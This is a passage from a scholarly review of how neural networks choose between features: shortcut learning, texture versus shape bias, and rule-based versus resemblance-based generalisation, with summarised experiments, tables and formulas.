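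Rules about sameness are harder to apply to photographs than to tokens. Two copies of "ks" are identical, while two green objects differ in shade, lighting and outline, so a network must first identify what counts as the same. Even if language models can apply such rules to tokens, vision transformers may not be able to apply them to unfamiliar objects. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports one encouraging parallel in models that handle both images and text. These models use an object's location as a kind of index that keeps its colour and shape together, whatever they are.

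It may also matter whether a model learns a rule from its prompt or in training. In the Llama experiments, the model had to infer the pattern from examples in the prompt, whereas an image classifier learns its categories through changes to its weights. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which transformers generalised by rule from what they had learned in training, but by similarity from examples in the prompt. If that holds widely, ABA is an exception, and success on it is weak evidence of how a model would treat a dax and two feps in its prompt.

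The most important difference is that arbitrary tokens leave a network nothing to use except the abstract rule. The task can show that a network can learn such a rule, but not that it would use one when colour, texture and background also predict the label. Only Li and Webb's bias experiment offers an alternative to the rule, since a network could use either the match between tokens or their type. With 100 tokens and complete bias, the network used the type. With 10,000 tokens, it used the match, even though the type was just as reliable, and it made no errors when the types were swapped. This is probably because learning the types of 10,000 tokens is harder than learning to compare two of them.

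## The case that ease of learning decides which features are used

Li and Webb's networks seem to have used whichever of two reliable cues was easier to learn. The third view of feature selectivity extends this explanation to networks in general. Training changes the weights to reduce the error, so a network first learns features that are easy to extract and predict the labels well enough. Few errors then remain to drive the learning of harder features.

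### A dot pattern against a code of symbols

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, tested a simple feature against a more complicated one. They generated 30-by-30-pixel black-and-white images in three classes, with two cues to the class. One was a pattern of 27 dots, which were spread evenly in the first class, concentrated in the centre in the second and in the corner in the third. The other was a combination of three small symbols at random positions: one plus sign and two crosses for the first class, two plus signs and one cross for the second, and three plus signs for the third.

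They trained separate networks on 22,500 images with one cue or both, then tested each network on new images. The table gives the accuracy of a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Guessing would give about 33 per cent.

| Training images | Tested on both cues | Tested on symbols alone | Tested on patterns alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols alone | 67.93% | 100% | 38.69% |
| Patterns alone | 79.18% | 33.48% | 99.25% |
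| Both cues | 97.46% | 33.26% | 96.17% |
| Both cues, with 23% of patterns misleading | 96.31% | 85.01% | 77.38% |

The network trained on both cues learned nothing useful about the symbols and reached 97.46 per cent accuracy, although the symbols would have allowed it to classify every image correctly.

Testing the network on symbols alone is not quite conclusive, because it had never trained on images without a dot pattern. But Wolnitza and Dellen also tested it on images in which 23 per cent of the dot patterns belonged to the wrong class. It scored 75.61 per cent, close to the 77 per cent it would get by always following the pattern.

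Networks needed about 849 epochs, or passes through the training images, to learn the symbols alone, but only about 95 to learn the patterns alone. With both cues present, they needed about 46. Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that a network can make its error small using either cue, and that training ends at whichever solution it reaches first.

When they trained a new network with 23 per cent of the patterns misleading, patterns alone could no longer reduce the error far enough. The network then learned both cues, as the last row of the table shows. On new images with the same share of misleading patterns, it scored 87.09 per cent, more than the patterns alone would allow.

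This remedy did not work for every network. Networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units, given the same misleading patterns, scored 32.99 per cent on symbols alone and 93.36 per cent on patterns alone. Networks of that size could learn the symbols, since they reached 98.97 per cent when the symbols were the only cue.

The experiment doesn't fully support the title's claim about abstraction. Wolnitza and Dellen define a cue's level by how much training it needs, so they found that networks use the cue they would learn faster on its own. The symbols may have been slow to learn mainly because of the network architecture rather than abstraction. The networks were fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel, so they had to learn what a plus sign looks like at each position. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and might learn the symbols much more easily.

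### Predictivity and availability

To explain anything, this view needs a measure of ease that does not depend on which features the network ends up using. One such measure is how long a network takes to learn each cue alone. Another, found by Hermann and Lampinen (2020) in *What shapes feature representations?*, is how well a linear probe can read a feature from an untrained network.

One study used pictures of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In the upper layers of two untrained convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest feature to read, followed by shape and then texture. The study then trained the networks on pictures in which two features predicted the label equally well. Colour became much easier to read than shape, and shape much easier than texture, so the order before training predicted which feature the networks would favour. The other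 feature was sometimes harder to read than before training, even though it predicted every label.

Probes show only which features a network represents, so Hermann and Lampinen ran a second experiment to test which ones it uses. As in the later study by Lampinen and colleagues, the inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones, with an easy feature and a hard one that required combining several inputs. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did, from 50 to 100 per cent. They measured the network's reliance on each feature with test inputs in which the other no longer predicted the label. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80 per cent of the time. However, the network was trained on only 256 examples, and with more it might have relied more on the hard feature.

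*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two influences on which features a network uses, predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the label) and availability (how easily the network can extract it). A shortcut is a feature that is more available but less predictive than the core feature. For example, texture often identifies an animal, but it may fail for a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's.

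To vary the two influences separately, they built each input from a shortcut value $z_s$ and a core value $z_c$, whose signs usually matched the label:

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set the size of each feature in the input. Increasing $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without making it more predictive. The researchers then compared a trained network with the best possible classifier:

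$$\text{shortcut bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{network}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Reliance ranges from −1, if the answers follow only the core feature, to 1, if they follow only the shortcut. The subtraction is needed because the two features were correlated, so even the best classifier might partly use the shortcut.

When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, networks relied more on the larger one. If the difference in size was big enough, they relied more on the larger feature even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and much weaker in networks without a nonlinear function between their layers.

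A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks describes when a network is more sensitive to a less predictive feature than to a more predictive one. Let $\mu$ be the average distance of a feature's value from zero on the correct side, which is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90 per cent of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85 per cent of the time. A network whose units replace negative sums with zero is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $\alpha\mu$, so it favours the less predictive of these two features once that feature's $\alpha$ is about a quarter larger. The proof relies on several approximations and establishes the direction of the bias better than its size, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

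The same thing happens with pictures. When a circle and a square both indicated the label by their colour, an 18-layer network relied more on whichever covered more pixels. If the circle was four times as available as the square, the network favoured it even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues also trained networks to classify birds against different backgrounds. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much more steeply than it did for an optimal classifier. Making the bird larger or removing patches or colour from the background improved accuracy on these birds.

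### How an easy feature holds back a relation

In June 2026, LaBonte and Muthukumar proved how this can happen in a case close to the dispute over rules (*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*). Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, so the correct rule depends on the relation between them, and neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number is a shortcut that agrees with the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

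At first, the network's weights for the shortcut and for the relation grow at a similar proportional rate. But the shortcut has a large head start because it receives an extra push about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, that is ten times as large. The shortcut soon determines nearly all of the network's answers.

Learning the relation then becomes harder still. Each example affects the weights in proportion to

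$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin, which measures how strongly the network's output favours the correct label. An undecided example has a margin of 0 and counts for 0.5. Once the shortcut has raised the margin to 4, the example counts for only 0.018. Most examples would have helped to teach the relation, but now they barely change the network.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0 per cent on examples where it does not. This holds even with about as much training as the network would need to learn the relation if there were no shortcut. The proof covers two-layer networks and requires the conflicting examples to become vanishingly rare.

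If their share stays fixed, the relation may recover. In a simplified calculation for a single unit, its weight grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is about 0.09 when 1 per cent of examples conflict and 0.40 when 10 per cent do, so the relation grows more than four times as fast at 10 per cent. In simulations with 100 inputs, the shortcut still dominated when 10 per cent of examples conflicted, but the network learned the relation when enough of them did. It also kept the shortcut, with some units carrying the relation and others the shortcut. This result fits the effect of the misleading patterns in Wolnitza and Dellen's shallow network, but not in their ten-layer one.

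*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, so availability is not entirely fixed in advance. Researchers can therefore separate predictivity from availability easily when they construct the data, but less easily when they measure a trained network.

### Texture against shape

The best-known dispute over shortcuts concerns photographs. Many researchers once assumed that convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer to make 1,280 cue-conflict images from 16 categories, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They then showed the images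 to people and to networks trained on ImageNet.

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 per cent of the time, AlexNet 42.9 per cent and VGG-16 17.2 per cent. The networks had also done worse than people on silhouettes and outline drawings, but those images look very different from photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to avoid that problem.

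Texture was probably enough to classify the original ImageNet photographs. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0 per cent of them. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every photograph with the style of a random painting, the same design reached only 10.0 per cent. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs chose shape in 81 per cent of its cue-conflict answers.

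In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found that networks learned shape at least as easily as texture, contrary to the suggestion that texture is easier. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify images with conflicting cues, either by shape or by texture. The cleanest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, so the shapes and textures came from the same alphabet.

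"The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks" traced the bias mostly to the training data. A standard procedure trains networks on random crops of each photograph, some as small as 8 per cent of its area, which often cut off the outline of the object. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. Colour distortion, blur, noise, larger crops and longer training together raised it to 62.2 per cent, although accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent.

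After ImageNet training, ResNet-50 used texture more than shape, but in Hermann and Lampinen's pictures of simple objects, texture was the feature it represented least. No fixed ranking of features fits both results, so the ease-of-learning view can account for them only if how easy a feature is to learn depends on both the network and its data.

### Removing a feature instead of setting it against another

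In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) rejected the original finding and raised three objections to the cue-conflict images and procedure. The "texture" in the images also included colour and pieces of shape, such as parts of an outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so the texture category took up more of the image. Human participants had answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

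They also argued that a conflict between cues shows which cue is more conspicuous, not how much a network depends on it. They instead proposed feature suppression, which removes one kind of information from an image and measures how much accuracy falls. To suppress shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall form (global shape), and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts (local shape). They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey.

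Twenty people and a range of networks classified images from 16 categories. The table shows how much of their original accuracy they kept.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | With texture reduced | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
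| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet50 kept about 80 per cent of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28 per cent when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape. Modern training more than doubled the 28 per cent figure without changing the architecture, so the weakness is not built into convolutional networks. Some newer designs, such as EfficientNet, did not improve. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, came closest to people.

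The figures of 80 and 28 per cent are not directly comparable, because the two operations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape. A network that depended on texture could therefore do fairly well on the filtered images. The shuffle also created artificial edges between the pieces. Comparing people with networks is safer, since both classified the same altered images.

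The disagreement is partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted any pattern with uniform statistics, so some of their texture images showed many copies of one object, such as a mass of bottles. Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. Both findings are compatible with networks that recognise small pieces of an object but make too little use of how those pieces fit together.

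Burgert and colleagues' comparison of different kinds of image is more useful for the third view. They trained ResNet50 on five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. Networks trained on photographs lost the most performance when shape was missing. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour, which matters in judging skin or stained tissue, except on a collection of chest X-rays, which had no colour. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended most on texture, probably because fields and residential areas have characteristic surfaces but no standard outline. Since all the networks had the same architecture, these differences must come from the data and the task.

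### The dispute in 2026

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both methods. They found that many cue-conflict images are hard for anyone to recognise. When 88 people identified the cues, their agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement. Networks choosing from all their usual categories identified the shape in 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent.

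They also object to reporting only the ratio of shape to texture answers, because a network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right has the same ratio as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent right. They criticise Burgert and colleagues on similar grounds, and add that suppression did not fully account for fine texture.

Their replacement uses 6,000 images from ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. Each image contains only one cue. For each cue, they calculate a network's sensitivity from the rank $r_i$ of the correct category among all its guesses for image $i$:

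$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct first guess scores 1, and a correct category ranked fourth scores 0.25. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of texture and shape sensitivity. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, nearly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the older cue-conflict images.

Testing with one cue in each image is a better measure of what a network can recognise, but it doesn't show which cue the network follows when shape and texture conflict. A network could recognise an hourglass by shape and a strawberry by texture, and still follow texture whenever the two disagree. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used a new set of conflicting images and again found that standard vision networks mostly followed texture, while guidance from language during training moved them towards shape. The original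 result still holds for conflicts of this kind, but it no longer supports the broader claim that convolutional networks have little use for shape.

### Shortcuts in larger models

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, have a similar bias towards written words. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) gave them the Stroop test, and the colour word consistently had more influence than the ink colour across models and visual conditions. In CLIP, the word was also more prominent in the internal representation, as one would expect if it were the more available feature. But Lampinen and colleagues found that prominence alone does not establish which features a network uses.

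A model can follow one source without giving it more weight. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives it. If the text provides evidence of strength 4 and the picture evidence of strength 1, a model that weights the picture twice as heavily will still follow the text, by 4 to 2. Barua and colleagues found that this can happen in real models, and their two-parameter formula predicted the models' answers for new combinations of degraded text and images. A model's answer in a cue conflict may therefore reflect how clear each cue was, which is also part of Kim and colleagues' complaint about the texture tests.

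Shortcuts can also replace reasoning steps. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes models trained on arithmetic problems with written intermediate steps. In some problems, one number had a value, such as 0, that was directly linked to the answer. The models skipped steps more often on these problems throughout training. A large language model may take a similar shortcut when a prompt mentions that a famous professor favours one of the options.

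### What ease leaves unexplained

Supporters of a psychological explanation can accept most of these results and still object that ease itself needs explaining. A plus sign at a random position may be hard for a fully connected network to learn and easy for a convolutional one. Texture is highly predictive in ImageNet but useless once every photograph has the style of a random painting. Saying that a network learned the easier feature therefore summarises facts about its architecture and data, and those facts explain the result. This is a reason to measure ease before training a network that could use either feature, as Hermann and Lampinen did. It does not make the view empty, because their measure correctly predicted which feature the network would rely on more.

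Changing the data can also lead networks to use the more abstract cue. Misleading patterns made Wolnitza and Dellen's shallow networks learn the symbols, and a larger vocabulary led Li and Webb's networks to use matches instead of token types. The third view predicts these reversals, because the changes in the data make the simple cue less predictive or harder to learn, but the reversals refute the stronger claim that networks always use the less abstract cue.

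Language models provide further evidence against that claim. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found that, during training, a small GPT-2 model treated words as members of a general class before it learned how individual words behave. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar. These models also learned the most abstract patterns first, applied them too widely, and only later learned more local restrictions. This may be because a pattern shared by a whole class of words recurs far more often than any fact about a single word. If so, the abstract pattern was easier to learn, and a network can acquire a general rule for the same reason that it acquires a shortcut.

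Proponents of the perceptual view have a different objection. Ease of learning explains which features a network uses by default, but not how that default can change from one moment to the next. Skaza and colleagues' network responded to different parts of an image when it received different verbal instructions, with no further training. A proponent of the third view could reply that the instruction was itself a predictive feature, and that training taught the network to combine it with the image. This explains how the network acquired the ability, but one still has to describe the mechanism that training produced to explain how a particular instruction changes which part of the image affects the answer.

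## Whether networks classify by one feature or by overall resemblance

Ease of learning may determine which feature a network favours, but not whether the network classifies by that feature alone or by an object's overall resemblance to the training examples. If the examples show that a feature is irrelevant, a rule-based learner should ignore it, while a resemblance-based learner should still count it.

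### Three training conditions

Dasgupta and colleagues test this by varying which daxes and feps a learner sees before it has to label a green circle.

| Condition | Training objects | Rule-based learner | Resemblance-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Either label | Either label |
| Zero-shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
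| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond and purple circle (feps) | Dax | Either label |

In the zero-shot condition, the training set contains no circles. Both learners label the green circle "dax", because colour is the only feature that separates the training objects and the only one it shares with either of them. Partial exposure adds a purple circle to the training set, which fits the colour rule but leaves a resemblance-based learner with a tie between the two labels.

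The protocol yields two measures. If $A$ is a learner's accuracy on the green circle, with "dax" as the correct answer, then

$$\text{feature-level bias}=A_{\text{cue conflict}}-0.5$$

$$\text{exemplar-versus-rule propensity}=A_{\text{zero-shot}}-A_{\text{partial exposure}}$$

Feature-level bias ranges from −0.5 for a learner that always classifies by shape to 0.5 for one that always classifies by colour. The propensity is 0 for a rule-based learner and rises the more the added circle harms classification.

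The attention-weighted similarity model gives a rough idea of how large a propensity to expect. Under partial exposure, Dasgupta and colleagues show the green diamond twice as often as each fep, so that both labels are equally common. With equal weights on colour and shape, the model gives "dax" a probability of 73 per cent in the zero-shot condition and 59 per cent with partial exposure. The difference is a propensity of 0.14.

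Dasgupta and colleagues tested the measure on learners whose method they knew. They used points on a plane so that neither feature was easier to learn. A linear classifier, which can use only straight boundaries, had a propensity of zero. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to the training points, had a high propensity. Small neural networks fell in between, and wider ones relied more on resemblance.

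### Film reviews and faces

The next tests used recurrent and convolutional networks, which were standard at the time. A small recurrent network learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film". After training only on reviews without the word, the network correctly classified 84 per cent of the test reviews, all of which contained it. Dasgupta and colleagues then added training reviews that contained "film" and had the opposite sentiment to the test reviews. Accuracy fell to 30.1 per cent, giving a propensity of 0.54.

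In the cue-conflict condition, the network followed the sentiment only 19.7 per cent of the time, a feature-level bias of −0.3. Resemblance alone can't explain a score that low, since a network that chose the two labels equally often would have scored 50 per cent. The word was also much easier to learn than the sentiment.

Dasgupta and colleagues separated the two influences better by using photographs of faces. They trained residual networks of many sizes on six pairs of features, such as an open mouth and lipstick. The propensity depended partly on which feature was easier to learn, but it stayed above zero even after they accounted for this. Network size made no difference.

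One of these networks was trained to distinguish men from women, with blond hair as an irrelevant feature, and was tested on blond men. It scored 60.22 per cent when its training photographs included blond women and 75.12 per cent when they did not. Removing the photographs of blond women therefore improved the result, even though a network that did not use hair colour could have classified them correctly.

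The network's result does not seem to come simply from learning the spurious correlation that the blond women created between hair colour and sex. In the partial-exposure condition, the correlation between the two features is 0.58. Dasgupta and colleagues built another training set with the same correlation but a different mixture of objects. In terms of daxes and feps, 82.5 per cent of the feps and 25 per cent of the daxes were circles. After training on this set, the network's accuracy on the test combination was close to the zero-shot level.

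The correlation therefore doesn't determine how a network generalizes. But the new mixture contains green circles, which the other conditions withhold, so some of the improvement probably came from seeing them. In the test with points on a plane, though, accuracy was already much higher when only 1 or 10 per cent of the daxes were circles.

### Learning in weights and learning in context

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the partial-exposure test to transformers that learned either in their weights, through training, or in context, from labelled examples in the prompt (*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*). Each object was a list of 64 numbers, 32 for each feature, so neither feature had an advantage.

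When every object kept the same label throughout training, the transformers followed the rule every time. In another version, labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the transformers had to read them from the prompt. They chose the label that matched on one feature as often as the label that matched on the other, as a resemblance-based learner would. The prompt also contained a third label, to check that the transformers were not choosing at random.

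The first result is hard to reconcile with the results on film reviews and faces, because those networks also learned in their weights but did not follow the rule. Differences in how easy the features were can't be the whole reason, because the small networks that classified points on a plane had equally easy features and still fell between the two extremes. The studies also differ in architecture, number of categories and how cleanly the input separates the features, so comparing them does not show which difference matters.

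Transformers don't inherently classify by overall resemblance when they learn from a prompt. When Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which the right answer always followed the rule, the transformers applied the rule to new sequences too.

They then tested a language model with 70 billion parameters. In one prompt, a red triangle and a red square were both "hib", a blue square was "fep", and the model had to label a blue triangle. The baseline prompt left out the red square, which made it a cue conflict. Including the red square made the model more likely to follow colour and answer "fep". An equivalent prompt in which shape predicted the label made the model more likely to follow shape. In both cases the rule's answer was the rarer label in the prompt, so the model was not just repeating the most common one.

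A model with 1 billion parameters hardly changed its answers. Using larger transformers trained on number lists did not help either, so size alone doesn't produce the effect. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary text favors rule-like generalization and that only large models learn this from it.

More recent tests also find that language models prefer simple rules when learning from examples in a prompt. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gave GPT-4 labelled strings of zeros and ones that fitted two rules, one that copied the first digit and one that took a majority vote of three digits. GPT-4 followed the single digit, but switched to the majority when only the majority fitted the examples. Since the single digit always came first in the string, part of the preference may have been for its position. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) found that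 several language models did worse on numerical concepts that needed longer logical formulas. This fits a bias towards simple rules, although longer formulas may also take more computation to apply.

The contrast between weights and context does not extend to all kinds of generalization. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and McClelland, 2025) reports that language models can fail at simple reversals of relations they learned through finetuning, and that in some cases they generalize better when the same information is in the prompt. Adding a model's in-context inferences to its training data improved the results. A model that follows a rule in weights on the dax test may therefore still fail to reason systematically from what its weights contain.

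### Resemblance between words

A language model can also follow a regular pattern without using a rule. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) studies how GPT-J turns made-up adjectives into nouns. English adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", while those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary. A rule can rely on the adjective's ending, whereas a resemblance-based learner compares the whole word with stored examples.

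Hofmann and colleagues fitted a rule-based model and Nosofsky's generalized context model to the adjectives in GPT-J's training text, then checked how often each model predicted GPT-J's choice. The table shows the better of two versions of each model.

| Adjective ending | Rule-based model | Resemblance-based model |
|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
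| -ous | 65.7% | 70.3% |

The regular endings cannot show which model is better. The resemblance model does better on the variable endings, but only the difference for "-ous" is statistically significant, so Hofmann and colleagues go too far in saying that their findings refute rules.

Individual words give stronger evidence. For the invented word "pepulative", the rule-based model predicts "-ity", because most similar adjectives take it. GPT-J preferred "-ness", as in the close neighbour "manipulativeness", which occurs 1,544 times in its training text, compared with 26 times for "manipulativity". Word frequency also affected GPT-J's preferences among regular forms, which a rule that treats every "-able" word alike would not predict. But a model could store familiar words and still use a rule for new ones, so frequency effects on new words such as "pepulative" are better evidence against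 a rule.

Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, describe a mechanism that could produce this kind of selectivity without a rule. They gave five small language models lists of four words from one category, such as birds or sports. They measured how the first three words changed the model's internal representation of the fourth, and tried to predict that change as

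$$c=A\,\bar{s}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average of the four words' representations when each stands alone, and $A$ is a matrix that strengthens some features and weakens others. The matrix is the same for every list.

Suppose colour is coded as +1 for green and −1 for purple, and shape as +1 for circle and −1 for diamond. A green circle and a green diamond average to (1, 0), so the average keeps colour and shape cancels out. The matrix can then strengthen colour further if colour has usually been useful for finding what things have in common.

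In most layers, predictions for new lists scored over 80 per cent of the maximum possible for any method that ignores word order. A matrix that could only rotate the average, without changing the strength of any feature, did much worse. A more flexible network, which could adjust the features to each list, did no better. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models mostly reuse general information about which features matter. This resembles attention weights learned in advance. However, the categories were familiar, and a new category like the daxes might require something else.

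Ignoring a feature is useful only if the feature is irrelevant. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested whether language models recognise that red airplanes are fast, because airplanes are, and that airplanes with broken engines are not fast. In the test with irrelevant additions such as "red", the smallest model passed for 71.4 per cent of 199 pairs of a category and a property, and two of the larger models passed for 95.5 per cent.

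These figures are weaker evidence that models ignore colour than they seem, because a model passed if "fast" was at least about as likely after "airplanes" as after "red airplanes". It would therefore also pass if "red" made "fast" much less likely. Additions that should strengthen the property, such as strong engines, raised its probability in 81.9 per cent of cases for the smallest model but only about half for the largest. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise the bare statement. When they trained a small model from scratch, repeating such statements word for word made its knowledge less flexible, while a mixture of examples, exceptions and conditions helped.

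### Pictures and descriptions

Whether a model classifies objects by shape or colour can depend on whether it sees them in pictures or reads about them. In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families. A prompt might call a green cube a dax and a yellow sphere a fep, then ask what to call a yellow cube. The models generally favoured shape over colour, and did so more strongly with photographs than with descriptions. When they had to pick the odd one out of a group, however, Claude showed a stronger shape preference with text.

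Models also relied more on shape when a description mentioned shape first than when it mentioned colour first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models treat the order as a hint about which feature matters, because people tend to mention what is relevant, whereas a photograph shows every feature at once. Word order does not explain why Chan and colleagues' language model preferred colour, since they averaged over both orders.

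These tests measure only feature-level bias. Without a partial-exposure condition, they can't distinguish a model that uses shape alone from one that gives shape extra weight in an overall comparison.

Tests that change an object gradually are more informative. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, gave five vision-language models a picture of an object with an invented name, then changed the object in up to 20 steps. Changing its shape reduced the models' reuse of the name more than changing its texture did. The name's probability could be measured in three of the models, and it fell as the changes accumulated. Classifying by weighted resemblance would produce this decline, but a model with a shape rule might also become less certain as the shape changed.

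The models' existing knowledge also affected their answers. They often kept the usual name for a familiar object, such as a chair, and were most likely to use the invented name for objects unlike anything real.

Feature-level bias can also differ between people and networks that learn from the same pictures. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught categories based on size, shape or pattern to 24 children aged five to seven and to a convolutional network. With one labelled pair out of six and closely matched pictures, the children scored 100 per cent on shape and 69 per cent on size, while the network scored 53 per cent on shape and 91 per cent on size. The network had some extra help because its training included whether each unlabelled pair matched, information the children did not get.

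### The six category types

In 1961, the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins devised a broader test. Three features with two values each give eight objects, and there are six basic ways to divide these into two categories of four. If a three-digit code such as 010 gives an object's values on the three features, one category in each type contains these objects:

| Type | Objects in the category | Description |
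|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | The first feature is 0 |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | The first two features match |
| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | The first feature is 0, except that 101 replaces 011 |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | At least two features are 0 |
| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | The first feature is 0, except that 111 replaces 011 |
| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | An even number of features are 1 |

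In the classic result, people find Type I easiest and Type VI hardest, and Type II easier than Types III, IV and V, which are about equally difficult. Type II is the most informative because two features are enough to classify its objects, whereas members of a Type IV category simply resemble one another. When the similarity model stores all eight objects and weights their features equally, it classifies them correctly 61 per cent of the time for Type II and 69 per cent for Type IV. If all its attention goes to the first two features, the Type II figure rises to 70 per cent. People's advantage on Type II therefore suggests that they somehow ignore the third feature.

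*Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (2014) reports that Type II is easier than Types III, IV and V only when adults learn to classify objects whose features are easy to separate. In a range of other conditions, Type II is harder than the other three.

Networks can classify by one feature or by overall resemblance, depending on their earlier training. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on thousands of small classification problems so that they could learn new categories from examples in context. One transformer trained on problems that a language model had written to resemble real ones, such as judging whether food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein. Its learning curves matched people's closely, with a mean squared error of 0.03. Another trained on artificial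 problems in which a weighted sum of the features always determined the category. Its error was 0.26, and it found Type II as hard as Type VI.

A follow-up, *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025), tested the better-fitting transformer on a different task with six features. As the transformer gained experience, its answers increasingly fitted a model that compares objects with stored examples, as people's answers do. The transformer therefore did not simply learn to use rules.

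Training on rules can have a similar effect on the six types. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) first trained a multilayer perceptron on 10,000 concepts drawn from a grammar of short logical formulas. The six types were then difficult for the network in the same order as for people, except that Type II was harder than Type III at two settings for how often training labels were wrong. On a related task with four features, the network's answers closely matched people's, while the same network without the earlier training gave every object a 52 per cent chance of belonging to the first category. The network's bias towards simple formulas therefore came from its earlier training, not its architecture.

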